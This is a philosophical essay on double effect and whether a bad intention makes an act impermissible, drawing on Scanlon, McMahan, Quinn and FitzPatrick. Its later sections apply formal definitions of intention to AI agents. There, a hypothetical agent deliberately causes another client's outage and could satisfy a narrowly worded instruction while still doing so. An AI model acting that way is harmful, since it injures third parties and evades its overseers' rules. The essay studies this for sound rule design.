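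Other cases involve deception. Suppose you tell a close friend how you plan to run for office, and she intends to run for the same post. It would be wrong of her to let you go on. Or suppose you tell your troubles to a man who seems sympathetic but finds them ludicrous and plans to put them into a comic novel. You may have a complaint against him even if he never writes it. In each case, the listener lets you confide in them under a false assumption about what they intend. Scanlon thinks this is what makes their behavior wrong, and that their intention matters only because your assumption was about it.

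*Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer 2010) summarizes the two categories that *Moral Dimensions* has for such cases. In expression cases, an agent presents himself as acting for certain reasons, like a man who pretends to worry about a rich relative's health because he hopes to benefit from her will. In expectation cases, other people deal with the agent only because they assume he has certain reasons. The relative might be generous to him because she thinks his concern is real. The basic requirement in both is not to mislead others about one's intentions or exploit their mistakes about them.

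Hospitals might be another example of shared expectations. Patients let staff drug them and cut them open on the understanding that the staff are trying to make them better. A doctor who withheld medicine to get a patient's organs would violate that understanding. Scanlon finds this plausible, but he doubts that the understanding has to be about anyone's aims. Patients could simply expect that staff will never let a patient get worse on the grounds that this would benefit somebody else. The explanation also doesn't apply to the driver, who has no such understanding with the dying man.

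Markoč thinks that expression cases threaten Scanlon's whole position. Scanlon has said that in these cases a bad reason makes the act blameworthy, and that this blameworthiness then counts against doing it. If that can happen with a phone call to a sick relative, Markoč sees nothing to stop it happening whenever someone acts for a bad reason. Scanlon could answer that the caller is communicating concern to his relative, whereas a bomber isn't telling the people below him anything about his motives. This would keep the exception narrow, but then the pretence itself would be the reason not to call, and it is unclear why Scanlon would need to appeal to blameworthiness.

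### Blame as a response to meaning

Scanlon defines the "meaning" of an act as the significance, for the agent and for others, of the agent's willingness to do it for the reasons he does. Lillehammer mentions a Mafioso who occasionally pays for his meal because he feels like showing off, without thinking about what he owes his host. He acts permissibly, since all he has to do is pay the bill, but the host would be wrong to take the payment as a sign of respect.

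On this account, blame is a response to an action's meaning. To judge that someone is blameworthy is to judge that her reasons for acting reveal attitudes that impair her relations with other people. To blame her is also to change one's own attitudes to her in the way this judgement makes appropriate. For example, a person who discovers that a friend has been deceitful might stop confiding in him and keep up the relationship only for convenience. This counts as blame even if the person doesn't feel angry or want to punish anyone. Scanlon thinks that blame doesn't depend on free will either, because people have reason to stop trusting a friend who is false to them, whether or not he could have acted otherwise.

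In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, Gibbard calls this part of Scanlon's book revolutionary and the part on permissibility masterful philosophical housekeeping. The two parts support each other. Gibbard imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, and we shouldn't want him to do anything else, but we have no reason to trust him afterwards. Scanlon can similarly say that Thomson's vengeful doctor may inject the drug, and that her colleagues would have good reason to treat her differently if they knew why she did it. This makes the irrelevance view easier to accept, because accepting it doesn't require anyone to be indifferent to the doctor's motives.

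### Can people choose their reasons?

*Moral Dimensions* also contains an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's being confused. In Markoč's reconstruction, it runs roughly like this:

1. An option can be permissible or impermissible only if the agent can choose whether to take it.
2. Nobody can choose what to believe.
3. So nobody can choose to believe that a certain fact is a reason for doing something.
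4. So nobody can choose to act for one reason rather than another.
5. So acting for one reason rather than another is never permissible or impermissible, although the act itself may be.

The second premise is widely accepted. If someone holds a gun to your head and orders you to believe that the First World War began in 1918, you may wish you could, but you can't. You might get yourself hypnotized, but Scanlon would say that you had then chosen to manipulate yourself, which isn't the same as choosing what to believe. W. D. Ross had similarly argued that a person can't summon a motive at a moment's notice, and so can't have a duty to act from it here and now.

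Scanlon applies the argument to a woman who rescues a man she hates because, if he died, his heir would have more money to spend on a political campaign against her. A defender of double effect might say she should save him for the right reason, but she can't choose to see his need as a reason. If it is impermissible to save him for her actual reason, it seems she may not save him at all, which is absurd. In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon uses this kind of case to accuse defenders of double effect of telling badly motivated people not to do what they are obliged to do. *Double-effect Reasoning Defended* rejects the accusation.

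McMahan first replies that the woman's reason isn't wrongful. Like refraining from theft only out of fear of prison, acting on it is acceptable but not admirable. Double effect rules out acting with a wrongful aim, but it doesn't require anyone to act for the best reason. Wołk reports a related complaint from Ralph Wedgwood, who says that Scanlon fails to distinguish an agent's intention from her motivation, which also includes her desires, emotions and beliefs. The rescuer's motivation is ugly, but she intends to save a man's life and keep some money away from an opponent. Wołk answers that Scanlon had examined desire and motivation at length in an earlier book. That answer doesn't really help, because the example still shows only that an act can be permissible when its motive is unattractive.

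McMahan's second reply is a case where Scanlon's argument seems to give the wrong result. A man could save a stranger's life with trivial inconvenience to himself. He doesn't care about her, and he would get no thanks or reputation for saving her. The only reason to save her is that she will otherwise die, and he doesn't see this as a reason. If he can't choose to see it as one, and can't act without some reason, he can't choose to save her. By the first premise, it isn't impermissible for him to let her die. Scanlon told Markoč that he doesn't assume people can act only for a reason, and without that assumption the conclusion doesn't follow. But McMahan quotes him as writing that "any action is guided by some aim", and it is unclear what aim could guide this man to save her.

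Finally, McMahan questions why permissibility should depend on choice in Scanlon's sense. Scanlon agrees that people *decide* whether something is a reason and are responsible for these decisions, but he denies that they *choose*, because deciding lacks an element of "free play". McMahan sees no reason why free play should matter. We condemn the indifferent man because he could have thought harder and seen that the stranger's life gave him a reason. In the same way, a pilot can think about the reasons for bombing a military facility and decide whether to pursue his cause as a tactical bomber or a terror bomber.

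This is a strong reply, and others have added to it. Lillehammer points out that people also have to judge which means to their ends are reasonable. If such judgements aren't choices, then acts done as means to an end, which are most acts, could never be impermissible. Scanlon limits his claim to "ultimate" reasons, but Lillehammer finds no explanation for this limit. Markoč objects that the argument would make it impossible to forbid lying. A man might tell a friend that his wife is unfaithful in order to deceive him, or say the same words as a prank that the friend will enjoy. Only the first is a lie, because of what the speaker is trying to do. Scanlon could say that the prankster, unlike the liar, goes on to reveal the truth, but explaining every lie that way would be awkward. The choice argument is probably the weakest part of Scanlon's case, and his account of the hospitals and the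 bombers doesn't depend on it.

### Humiliation and malice

Lillehammer thinks that some acts are wrong because of the agent's aim. Suppose someone tells your friends, in front of you, that you were eliminated in the preliminary round of a talent competition after the judges turned away in disgust. The story is true, it will come out eventually, and you would admit it if anyone asked. The speaker tells it only to humiliate you. Scanlon might say that the speaker's intention shows he is likely to bully you again, or that he has broken some deeper principle against taking advantage of people's vulnerability. Lillehammer thinks neither explanation is needed, because anyone who understands that this was deliberate humiliation already knows what was wrong with it.

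Scanlon discusses some wrongs similar to humiliation. He thinks the crucial feature of racial discrimination is that many people share the insulting attitude, so its victims lose access to important goods and opportunities. When an employer threatens to sack an employee unless she has sex with him, one explanation Scanlon gives for the wrong is that the employer subjects her to control he has no right to. Lillehammer doubts that either account fits a single act of humiliation, which needn't involve a widespread attitude or any control over the victim.

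But Scanlon can treat humiliation in the same way as Drug/Transplant. The speaker caused you pain without justification. He would also have acted wrongly if he had told the story just as cruelly to fill a silence, without caring how you felt. A better test would give him a justification, such as a last chance to warn your friends before they lend you their savings for a singing career. Many people would then say that he may tell the story, even if he only wants to humiliate you.

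Lillehammer's other example is harder for Scanlon. A punitive bomber carries out a raid with the same effects as a permissible strategic raid, but he does it only to exterminate the civilians. Most discussions of double effect are about harm as a means. Lillehammer suggests that it may matter whether a harm is the agent's ultimate end, even if it doesn't matter whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Although a justification for the raid is available, many people still judge it impermissible, as did most respondents to Markoč's survey about a similar bomber. Scanlon has to say that they are responding to the meaning of the raid.

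Wołk concludes that Scanlon's criticism is sound, but only against the absolute form of double effect. Wedgwood, who defends a weaker form, had already pointed out that Scanlon attacks the absolute one. Wołk concedes too much to the weaker form, because even on that form the prime minister would sometimes have to ask the commander about his intentions before saying whether a raid was permissible, which Scanlon finds implausible. Wołk argues more persuasively that Scanlon's contractualism could survive even if his criticism of double effect failed.

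That leaves open whether contractualism supports the irrelevance view. Lillehammer argues that it can be reasonable to reject a principle that ignores what people intend when they treat you in an otherwise permissible way. Scanlon had raised the same possibility in 2000. He wrote that the way to settle it was to ask what reasons people have to insist on principles that make permissibility depend on intention, or to reject them. For lack of space, he looked mainly at the reasons of the people an act affects, and hardly at those of the agents. The civilians under the punitive bomber might well want a principle that forbids his raid, since the principle could save their lives if no other pilot is available. But the people the raid would protect have an equally obvious reason to reject that principle.

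## The case that a bad intention can make an act impermissible

McMahan argues that the relevance of intention explains a wide range of firm moral beliefs, above all the belief that terrorism is almost always wrong although fighting a just war sometimes isn't. He doesn't try to derive that relevance from what people could reasonably reject. Anyone who thinks intention is irrelevant has to explain those beliefs in another way or give them up. Other philosophers continue to look for a more direct explanation of why it should matter whether someone aims at a harm. Stuchlik (2021), for example, defends a strict constraint against intentionally causing serious harm to innocent people in *Intention and Wrongdoing*.

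### Terrorism and just war

McMahan defines terrorism as intentionally harming innocent people to intimidate or coerce others connected with them, usually for political purposes. Just wars also kill innocent people, but the doctrine of double effect distinguishes them from terrorism because soldiers fighting justly kill innocent people only as a side effect. If people's right not to be killed is no stronger against intentional killing than against killing as a side effect, then, other things being equal, terrorism should be no worse than a military attack with as many innocent victims.

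Jonathan Bennett accepted this conclusion, and so allowed terror bombing under the same restrictions as tactical bombing. Others restrict killing as a side effect as severely as the traditional ban restricts intentional killing. Since almost all modern warfare kills many bystanders, their view amounts to pacifism in practice. McMahan admires the consistency of both positions, but most people who reject double effect don't want to hold either.

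Thomson's position is hard to hold consistently. She thought that someone who can escape a runaway trolley only by blowing it up may not do so if the explosion would kill a bystander. Yet she thought the tactical bomber may drop his bombs, and suggested the difference is that "there is a war on" and the stakes are higher. But high stakes would also count in favour of terror bombing, if it worked. Her later view, that a bystander may not turn a trolley from five people onto one, seems to rule out tactical bombing as well. McMahan argues that it would even condemn the Allied resistance to the Nazis, unless morality is different in war, and Thomson said she couldn't explain how it might be.

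Lionel McPherson proposed that the terrorism of groups such as the IRA or al-Qaeda is distinctively wrong because they use violence without authority from the people they claim to act for. McMahan raises two objections that seem decisive. First, some terrorism has had that authority. Democratic governments ordered the bombing of German cities and of Hiroshima with wide public support, and if anything the support makes the killing more horrifying. Second, a resistance movement that attacks only an occupying army may lack its people's approval without doing anything like terrorism.

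Scanlon's explanation is stronger. He says that a military advantage can justify civilian deaths, but that demoralizing the population isn't a military advantage. Cavanaugh, in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, finds this ad hoc. Churchill and Arthur Harris, who directed the British bombing of German cities, saw demoralizing the population as a way of fighting the war, and armies have also attacked civilians so that the fleeing population would get in the way of enemy troops. Scanlon can't reply that such advantages are impermissible, because that is what he is trying to explain. Moschella (2023) makes the same complaint in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*.

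McMahan takes the point further with a third pilot, whom he calls the eliminationist bomber. The enemy holds regular referendums on its unjust war and will surrender as soon as support drops below a certain level. The pilot bombs a district where nearly everyone supports the war, which kills enough voters to end it. He terrorizes nobody, and he kills as many civilians as the tactical bomber does, for the same just cause. According to McMahan, a military advantage has no value of its own and can justify deaths only because it serves the just cause. If civilian deaths are justifiable when a raid leads to victory through a military advantage, it is hard to see why they wouldn't be when it leads to victory without one. So Scanlon seems to be committed to permitting the eliminationist raid, which most people would condemn.

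Scanlon can respond with his tentative constraint that nobody may justify killing people by citing the advantages others would get from their deaths, which rules out the eliminationist's only justification. McMahan considers a similar reply, that it matters whether the deaths cause the good result or are only a by-product of what causes it. He finds it hard to believe that this could matter apart from anyone's intention to use the deaths. He cites Victor Tadros's argument that if causal order mattered in itself, it should be better for an asteroid to knock a trolley away from five people and towards one than for it to throw a large man into the trolley's path, and it doesn't seem better. But Scanlon's constraint is about what people may cite to justify killing someone, and nobody has to justify what an asteroid does.

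McMahan still has the advantage of simplicity. He can explain with one principle why terror bombing, the eliminationist raid and pushing the large man are wrong, while Scanlon needs a constraint that he hasn't managed to state in a form that fits all his own judgements. But the advantage is smaller than the comparison with terrorism first suggests. Most terrorists have no military justification that they could have acted on, so Scanlon can condemn what they do as firmly as McMahan can. The two disagree only about someone who has an adequate justification but acts for another reason, like the terror bomber who also destroys a military facility. Opinions about that case are much less settled than opinions about terrorism.

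### Rights against being used

The best-known rationale for such a principle comes from Warren Quinn. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) argues that some harmful choices are harder to justify because the agent presumes, offensively, that the victim is available for his purposes. In what Quinn calls "direct agency", people come to harm at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something to further his purpose (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He holds that this can be justified, but only by a greater benefit than would justify an equal harm that comes about in another way.

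McMahan reads this as a claim about rights. On this reading, people's right not to be harmed is stronger against someone who would harm them as a means. The children in the hospital therefore have a stronger claim against the terror bomber than against the tactical bomber, although the same bombs would kill them. If that is correct, the terror bomber wrongs the children, and his intention matters beyond what it reveals about him.

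Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that the rationale rules out too much. She describes a surgeon who would happily have cut up one patient to save five, and who refrained only to impress a senior colleague who believes in double effect. His reason for refraining makes sense only because he regards the patient as available for use. So if it is wrong to act on any intention that depends on that attitude, he acted wrongly in not taking the organs, which is absurd. Later, angry with himself for letting the five die, he turns a trolley away from five other people and onto one. He does this only because he thinks he should have used the patient, so on this rationale, turning the trolley seems wrong too.

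These examples work against a general ban on acting from a bad attitude, but Quinn doesn't need one. He can say that the wrong is harming people *by* using them. The surgeon harms nobody when he leaves the patient alone, and he doesn't use the man on the track for anything. Reibetanz notices that Quinn might be objecting to a way of treating people rather than an attitude. She replies that it would then be wrong to benefit people as a means without asking them, but that follows only if using people is wrong even when it does them no harm.

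Kershnar and Kelly raise a different objection in *The Right-Based Criticism of the Doctrine of Double Effect*. They argue that if people have stringent rights, infringing them is nearly always wrong whether the agent intends it or only foresees it, so intention could be at most an occasional tiebreaker. In one of their examples, Nazi invaders strap Jewish children to the fronts of their tanks. The children will die wherever the shells hit, but British gunners are more likely to stop a tank if they aim at a child's head, which is next to the weakest point in the armour. Kershnar and Kelly think that if the gunners may fire at all, they may aim at the heads.

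Many people will agree about the gunners, and the example is a serious problem for an absolute ban. It is a smaller problem for Quinn, who can say that stopping the invasion is important enough to justify even direct agency, especially when the children would be no better off if the gunners aimed elsewhere. The general argument is weaker than the example because it assumes that the strength of a right doesn't depend on the intentions of the person infringing it, which Quinn denies.

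### Kamm's objection and the Altruistic Killer

Frances Kamm denies that rights depend on intention in this way. In a passage that McMahan quotes, she asks whether the terror bomber's victims have a right that he act only for the right reason. She thinks they don't, because his reason doesn't change how the raid affects them. The tactical bomber would have been permitted to kill them with the same bombs. Kamm also imagines a nation that wants to kill its enemy's civilians, but attacks only when a legitimate target gives it a pretext and the deaths are proportionate to the target's importance. Its attacks harm civilians no more than they would if it wanted only to destroy the targets.

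McMahan replies that the same reasoning would undermine a distinction that Kamm accepts, between killing people and letting them die. His example, the Altruistic Killer, develops in stages:

1. An enemy is about to murder an innocent man. You could save him only by shooting the enemy, but your gun has such a recoil that it would break several of your bones. Because of this cost, you may let the man die.
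2. You are unusually altruistic and would normally accept the broken bones. But if this man dies, surgeons can use his organs to save several other people, so you decide to let the murder happen. If intention is irrelevant to permissibility, you still may.
3. You then realize that the murderer might damage the organs. To keep them usable, you shoot the man in the head yourself, and break your bones anyway.

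Nearly everyone will think you may not shoot him. But he would have died at the same time if you had done nothing, and you weren't required to save him, so shooting him makes him no worse off. Like the terror bomber's victims, he seems unable to point to anything affecting him as a reason against it. If he still has a right that you not kill him, then a right can depend on a fact about the agent that makes no difference to how the victim fares. In that case, McMahan sees no reason why the right not to be killed as a means couldn't be stronger than the right not to be killed as a side effect.

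McMahan considers two objections. The first is that you may let the man die because saving him would require a sacrifice, whereas not killing him requires none. McMahan answers that shooting him would still be wrong even if leaving him alone required a sacrifice. The second is that people may sometimes kill someone who is about to die anyway. In an example by Bernard Williams, a soldier is going to execute twenty villagers but will free nineteen if a traveller shoots one. Most people think the traveller may shoot. McMahan admits that he can't fully explain why the two cases differ, though he notes that in his own example you could have saved the man and instead use his death to benefit others.

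The Altruistic Killer is a good reply to Kamm's objection as she states it, because it shows that a victim can have a complaint about an act that leaves him no worse off. But it doesn't show that the complaint is ever about an intention. Scanlon can say that what you would lose by saving the man justifies letting him die, whatever you hope will happen to his organs, while the only possible justification for shooting him is what other people would gain from his death. The terror bomber who destroys a military facility has a better defence than the Altruistic Killer, because destroying the facility could justify his raid. So McMahan's example removes an obstacle to Quinn's view but gives that view little direct support.

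### What could justify an act of this type

In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, FitzPatrick (2003) defends double effect in a way that avoids the dispute about victims' complaints. He thinks Thomson and others have misunderstood how intention enters into the doctrine. Bombing a munitions plant is a type of act, and one pilot's raid is an instance of it. According to FitzPatrick, an act of this type is permissible, whatever the actual pilot intends, if it serves a sufficiently worthy end that someone could pursue in this way without intending anything illicit as a means.

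Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, sets out FitzPatrick's reasoning. A justification for an act is adequate only if a good, well-informed person could act on it without acting badly. A person who intends serious harm to innocent people typically acts badly. So nobody can normally justify a raid by saying that the deaths will frighten the enemy, because a pilot who acted on that justification would have to intend the deaths. The military importance of the plant can justify the same raid, since a good pilot could bomb it for that reason. The terror bomber may therefore bomb it too.

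Frugé objects that FitzPatrick cannot justify counting only the possible good intentions. If a raid is permissible because a pilot could carry it out with a good aim, then by the same reasoning it is impermissible because a pilot could carry it out with a bad one. Both are possible, so the raid would be both permissible and impermissible. But good and bad intentions can reasonably be treated differently, because one adequate justification is enough to make an act permissible, however many bad reasons there are for doing it. For example, the possibility that someone could visit a lonely neighbour to steal her jewellery doesn't count against visiting her.

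FitzPatrick's position is now very close to Scanlon's. Both say that the two bombers may drop their bombs if the plant is important enough, and that neither may if it isn't. They differ over why the enemy's terror can't justify the raid. FitzPatrick says that acting on this justification would involve intending the deaths of innocent people. Scanlon says, without appealing to intention, that the advantages of killing people don't count in favour of killing them. FitzPatrick's explanation covers more cases, but he still has to explain why it is bad to intend harm as a means, and he may need an argument like Quinn's to do so.

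Like Scanlon, FitzPatrick would give agents A and B the same verdict in the capacity case. He still uses intention to explain which justifications are acceptable, but gives up the claim that a particular agent's bad aim can make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. McMahan, Masek, Moschella and Cavanaugh want to keep some version of that claim.

### Acts that form character

In *Intention, Character, and Double Effect*, Masek argues that what people do changes their character as well as showing it. His first roller coaster ride, for example, showed that his childhood fear had faded, and it made the second ride easier. He thinks intending a harm shapes people more directly than knowingly causing it, because they seek the harm as well as cause it. A pilot who bombs a factory can hope that the patients in a nearby hospital survive, but a pilot who bombs the hospital to weaken morale can't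 do so without hoping for something that would make the raid pointless. The pilot who bombs the hospital therefore has to act malevolently towards the patients, and malevolence gets in the way of friendship and peaceful relations with other people.

Some critics accept that seeking a death for its own sake corrupts people, but not that seeking it as a means does. Masek replies that a mercenary who kills for money seems no better than someone who kills out of hatred. He also wouldn't let his children insult a friend's race as a means of winning a dare. He admits that he can't prove that the two pilots' different relations to the deaths shape their characters differently. He also concedes that a pilot who causes deaths as a side effect may become callous or reckless.

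Moschella gives a related argument from natural law theory, following John Finnis and Germain Grisez. She argues that when people choose something, even regretfully and only as a means, they set their will on it and make it part of who they are. She means this as a claim about the nature of choice, so it doesn't depend on evidence about how killing affects soldiers. She adds that a ban on damaging basic human goods, such as life and friendship, could only apply to intended damage, because every choice damages some good as a side effect, even if only by working on a paper instead of having dinner with friends. This gives anyone who believes in absolute bans a sensible reason to limit them to intended harms. But as she says, her defence depends on the wider theory being true, which she doesn't try to establish in the paper.

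Both arguments seem to misidentify what makes terror bombing wrong. Bombing a hospital is terrible because of what happens to the patients. Masek can agree that this is usually so, since he thinks pilots can also act wrongly by treating people unjustly. But when a military target justifies the harm to the patients, his only remaining objection is the effect on the pilot's character, and that looks like a weak reason not to carry out a raid that would win a just war. It looks even weaker as a reason for Thomson's vengeful doctor to leave her patient in agony.

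Moschella also tries to show that intention matters by comparing cases. Uwe Steinhoff, a critic of double effect, describes two arsonists. One is paid to burn down a building and knows that someone inside will die, while the other is paid to kill that person by burning it down. Moschella agrees with him that they are equally culpable. This doesn't undermine her view, because the doctrine says only that a harm may *sometimes* be acceptable as a side effect, and money doesn't make this one acceptable. She proposes a better pair of cases, in which a bystander can turn a trolley away from five people, but it will then kill a local politician whose policies the bystander thinks are harmful. In one version the bystander turns it only to save the five. In the other she also intends the politician's death, to end the policies. Moschella asks us to imagine the bystander explaining herself to the politician's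 husband afterwards, when only in the first version could she honestly say that politics had nothing to do with it.

The husband would certainly care about this, but Scanlon would expect him to, since the husband has learned something about what the act meant. For the difference to affect permissibility, the husband would have to be able to say that the bystander shouldn't have turned the trolley with that aim, even if the alternative was to let five people die. Moschella can answer that the bystander should have turned it solely to save the five. That answer again depends on how far people can choose their aims.

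Cavanaugh faces the same difficulty with Scanlon's charge that double effect would forbid the selfish woman from rescuing the man she hates. Cavanaugh answers that moral principles are for competent agents. Scanlon's own theory makes a similar assumption, since it depends on what people could reasonably reject if they were suitably motivated. If the woman can't act for a better reason, Cavanaugh would tell her to rescue him. She would then act "permissibly and wrongly", because the defect in her as an agent makes her act defective too.

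This is good advice, but it concedes a lot to Scanlon. He and Cavanaugh now agree that the rescue is permissible and that something about it is wrong, but they disagree about whether the fault is in the act or in how the woman decided. Cavanaugh still holds that a bad aim can make an act impermissible when nobody is obliged to perform it, as with most bombing raids. He needs to explain why the lack of an obligation matters so much, because if a bad aim leaves an obligatory rescue permissible but defective, it might do the same to a justified raid.

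### The commander and the competent pilot

McMahan argues that the terror bomber acts impermissibly, but that his superiors may still send him. Suppose a commander has correctly decided that destroying a military facility is worth the loss of the hospital next to it, and he has two pilots. One would fly the mission for the right reason, but the enemy would probably shoot him down, and if they didn't, he would probably miss. The other would almost certainly hit the target, but only because he wants to destroy the hospital and terrorize the enemy. McMahan thinks the commander may send the second pilot, even knowing that the pilot will act impermissibly.

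McMahan lists several reasons against sending the pilot. The pilot will stain his own moral record, it may be worse for the victims to be wronged than to die as a side effect of a justified attack, and an act done with a bad intention may be a worse event in itself. But he thinks the success of the mission outweighs all of these. He illustrates this with a choice between stopping a murderer from pushing 100 people off a cliff and stopping 101 other people from stumbling off one by accident. As long as the murderer will be locked up afterwards, McMahan would save the 101, because he thinks the malice in the murders doesn't outweigh one more death.

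The cliff example concerns only which harms to prevent, whereas the commander gives an order that he knows someone will carry out impermissibly. Some people will think this makes him complicit. McMahan answers that people in authority are generally responsible for what their subordinates do, while the subordinates are responsible for their own motives. What the commander wants done is justified, and he would be just as happy if the pilot did it with a better intention.

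This matters for rules because judging an agent's act impermissible is a separate decision from choosing whether to use that agent. The company in the capacity case could believe that B acts impermissibly in moving capacity for the sake of the outage, and still choose B over A because B makes fewer mistakes. It wouldn't have to test its agents' aims merely because those aims affect what the agents may do. But McMahan assumes that the commander knows what his pilot will do and that the mission is justified, and that the murderer at the cliff will have no chance to kill again. A company that expected B to look for other ways of causing outages would have a further reason to care about B's aim.

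McMahan also concedes that if he were designing morality from scratch, it might not occur to him to make intention relevant to permissibility. He keeps it because it fits so many beliefs that people already hold. Someone writing instructions for AI agents is much closer to starting from scratch, and has less reason to preserve a distinction just because it is familiar. On the other hand, the division of responsibility between commander and pilot is harder to apply to AI, because a commander has to choose among pilots whose motives he didn't create. If the company trained B itself, it could have trained B to care about loading times instead of the outage.

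## What it would be for an AI system to have an intention

The capacity case stipulates the aims of agents A and B. A company with real agents would have to know what makes it true that one of them aims at an outage, and it would prefer an answer that doesn't depend on whether software is conscious. Several computer scientists have proposed definitions of intention that require an account of what a system expects its actions to cause and which results it prefers, but don't require the system to feel anything.

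### Would the agent still act if the result were guaranteed?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple test. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if the insurers were going to pay him anyway, but he would still light it if Alice were going to lose her car anyway. So Bob intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. In general, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. The test also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get hold of the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were sure to arrive anyway.

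The test goes wrong when an agent has more than one reason to act. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner 2018) gives the example of Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch. He wants both dead and values each death equally. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so on the simple test he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by holding several outcomes fixed together. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if both victims were going to die anyway, but he would still have one if only one of them were, so he intends both deaths. If he had wanted only Rufus dead, he would have had no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, and Sibella's death would have been a side effect.

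They also have to explain why a surgeon whose operation could either cure or kill a dying patient intends only to cure him. They answer that an agent intends the best of the results it thinks possible. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a recommendation algorithm that is rewarded whenever a user watches something. The best possible result for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm can't influence whether that happens, yet under the earlier definition it is the only kind of watching the algorithm intends. Ward and colleagues avoid this problem by defining intention for outcomes in particular circumstances. They prove that, under their definition, an agent can intend only what it believes its decision causes.

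Their exact definition compares two policies, where a policy is a rule that settles what the agent does in each situation. The agent follows policy π and could have followed π̂ instead. Take a set of outcomes Y and, for each of them, a set of circumstances, collected in W. The central condition is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi}|W}\Big]$$

The left side is the total value (U) that the agent expects from following π. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if, in the circumstances W, the outcomes in Y were guaranteed to turn out as they would under π. When the right side is at least as large, the agent has no reason to prefer π. It then intends the outcomes in Y, provided that no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances also satisfies the condition. Without this proviso, Bob would count as intending to destroy the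 car, because guaranteeing both the money and the car's destruction would also remove his reason for lighting the fire.

### The capacity case in numbers

Suppose that moving the capacity counts as a loss of 40 for any agent, and leaving it alone has a value of 0. Agent A counts only the faster pages, which it values at 60. Agent B counts only the customers who switch to the shop because of the outage, which it values at 50. Agent C counts both, at the same values. The table shows what happens to C as the loss from moving the capacity grows.

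| Agent | Cost of moving | Value of moving | Value of staying put if the outage is guaranteed | Value of staying put if the speed is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 30 | 50 | 60 |

A gains 20 by moving and would gain nothing by staying put, even if the second service were going down anyway. A would therefore still move in that case, so the outage is a side effect. B gains only 10 by moving but would get 50 by staying put if the outage were guaranteed. B would then stay put, which means it intends the outage. These are the verdicts assumed in the capacity case.

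C is more difficult. With a guaranteed outage, staying put is worth 50 to C. Moving is worth 70 at a cost of 40, so C still moves, but only 30 at a cost of 80, so C stays put. On the simple test, then, C intends the outage at the higher cost but not at the lower one. On the exact definition, C intends it at both costs. At 40, fixing either outcome by itself isn't enough to make C stay put, but fixing both makes staying put worth 110, so C intends both, as Louis does. At 80, fixing either outcome by itself is enough, so C intends each of them.

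But the exact definition also has a gap, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition shares. If the cost is at least 50 but less than 60, a guaranteed speed-up is enough to stop C from moving, while a guaranteed outage isn't. At a cost of 55, for example, moving is worth 55, and staying put is worth 60 with the speed-up guaranteed and 50 with the outage guaranteed. Since the speed-up satisfies the condition alone, the pair is no longer a smallest set. C therefore counts as intending the outage at costs of 40 and 80, but not at 55.

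Even this result depends on how we divide up the benefits. Suppose that 30 of the 60 comes from new visitors and 30 from returning ones, and that we treat these as separate outcomes. At a cost of 55, holding both the outage and one group's orders fixed makes staying put worth 80, and holding only one of them fixed is not enough, so C now does intend the outage.

It is hard to believe that C's aims change in this way. C always counts the diverted customers as a reason to move, and gives them the same weight whatever the cost. The cost affects only whether they change its decision. At 40, C would have moved for the speed alone, but at 80 it wouldn't. A rule against aiming at outages could apply whenever C gives the customers weight, or only when they change its decision. Scanlon would presumably criticize C at every cost, because it always treats the stranded customers as a reason. Someone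 who mainly wants to prevent outages would worry more about C moving at 80, since that outage happens only because C values it.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a related test from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, who says that agents intend the effects whose absence would make the action a failure in their own eyes. If the second service stayed up, B's move would be a failure but A's wouldn't. C would come out 20 ahead at a cost of 40 and 20 behind at a cost of 80. So Duff's test also gives clear answers for A and B but a less clear one for C.

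What an agent intends can also depend on whether the model separates an event from the harm it causes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply their definition to Thomson's Loop case, in which the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the bystander intends the trolley to hit the man but doesn't intend him to die. If it has one variable for both, she intends his death. Similarly, B intends the outage but not the second client's loss of income. If the client were going to lose that income anyway while its service stayed up, no customers would switch to the shop, so B would still move the capacity. B could therefore obey an instruction never to aim at another client's losses and still take that client's service down on purpose. To prevent this, the instruction has to name the outage itself.

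### Direct and oblique intent

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, takes his definitions from the law, mostly English and American. He assumes that intent doesn't require a human brain, and mentions crows that bend wire into hooks to get food. To have intent, an algorithm needs a choice of actions, a model of what they cause, and a preference for some results over others. It directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and aims at it.

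An agent can intend a result that is unlikely. An assassin who takes a shot that will probably miss still intends to hit his target. An agent can also intend a result that it doesn't want for its own sake. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court found that he had nevertheless intended to corrupt a public official.

Oblique intent covers side effects that the agent regards as almost certain. Ashton discusses a man who puts a bomb on an insured plane to collect the payout. The man doesn't aim to kill the passengers, and because the bomb is unreliable, their deaths aren't almost certain when he plants it. But they are almost certain if the plane blows up as he plans, and that is enough for oblique intent. He has this intent even if the bomb turns out to be a dud, because oblique intent depends on what he believed when he acted.

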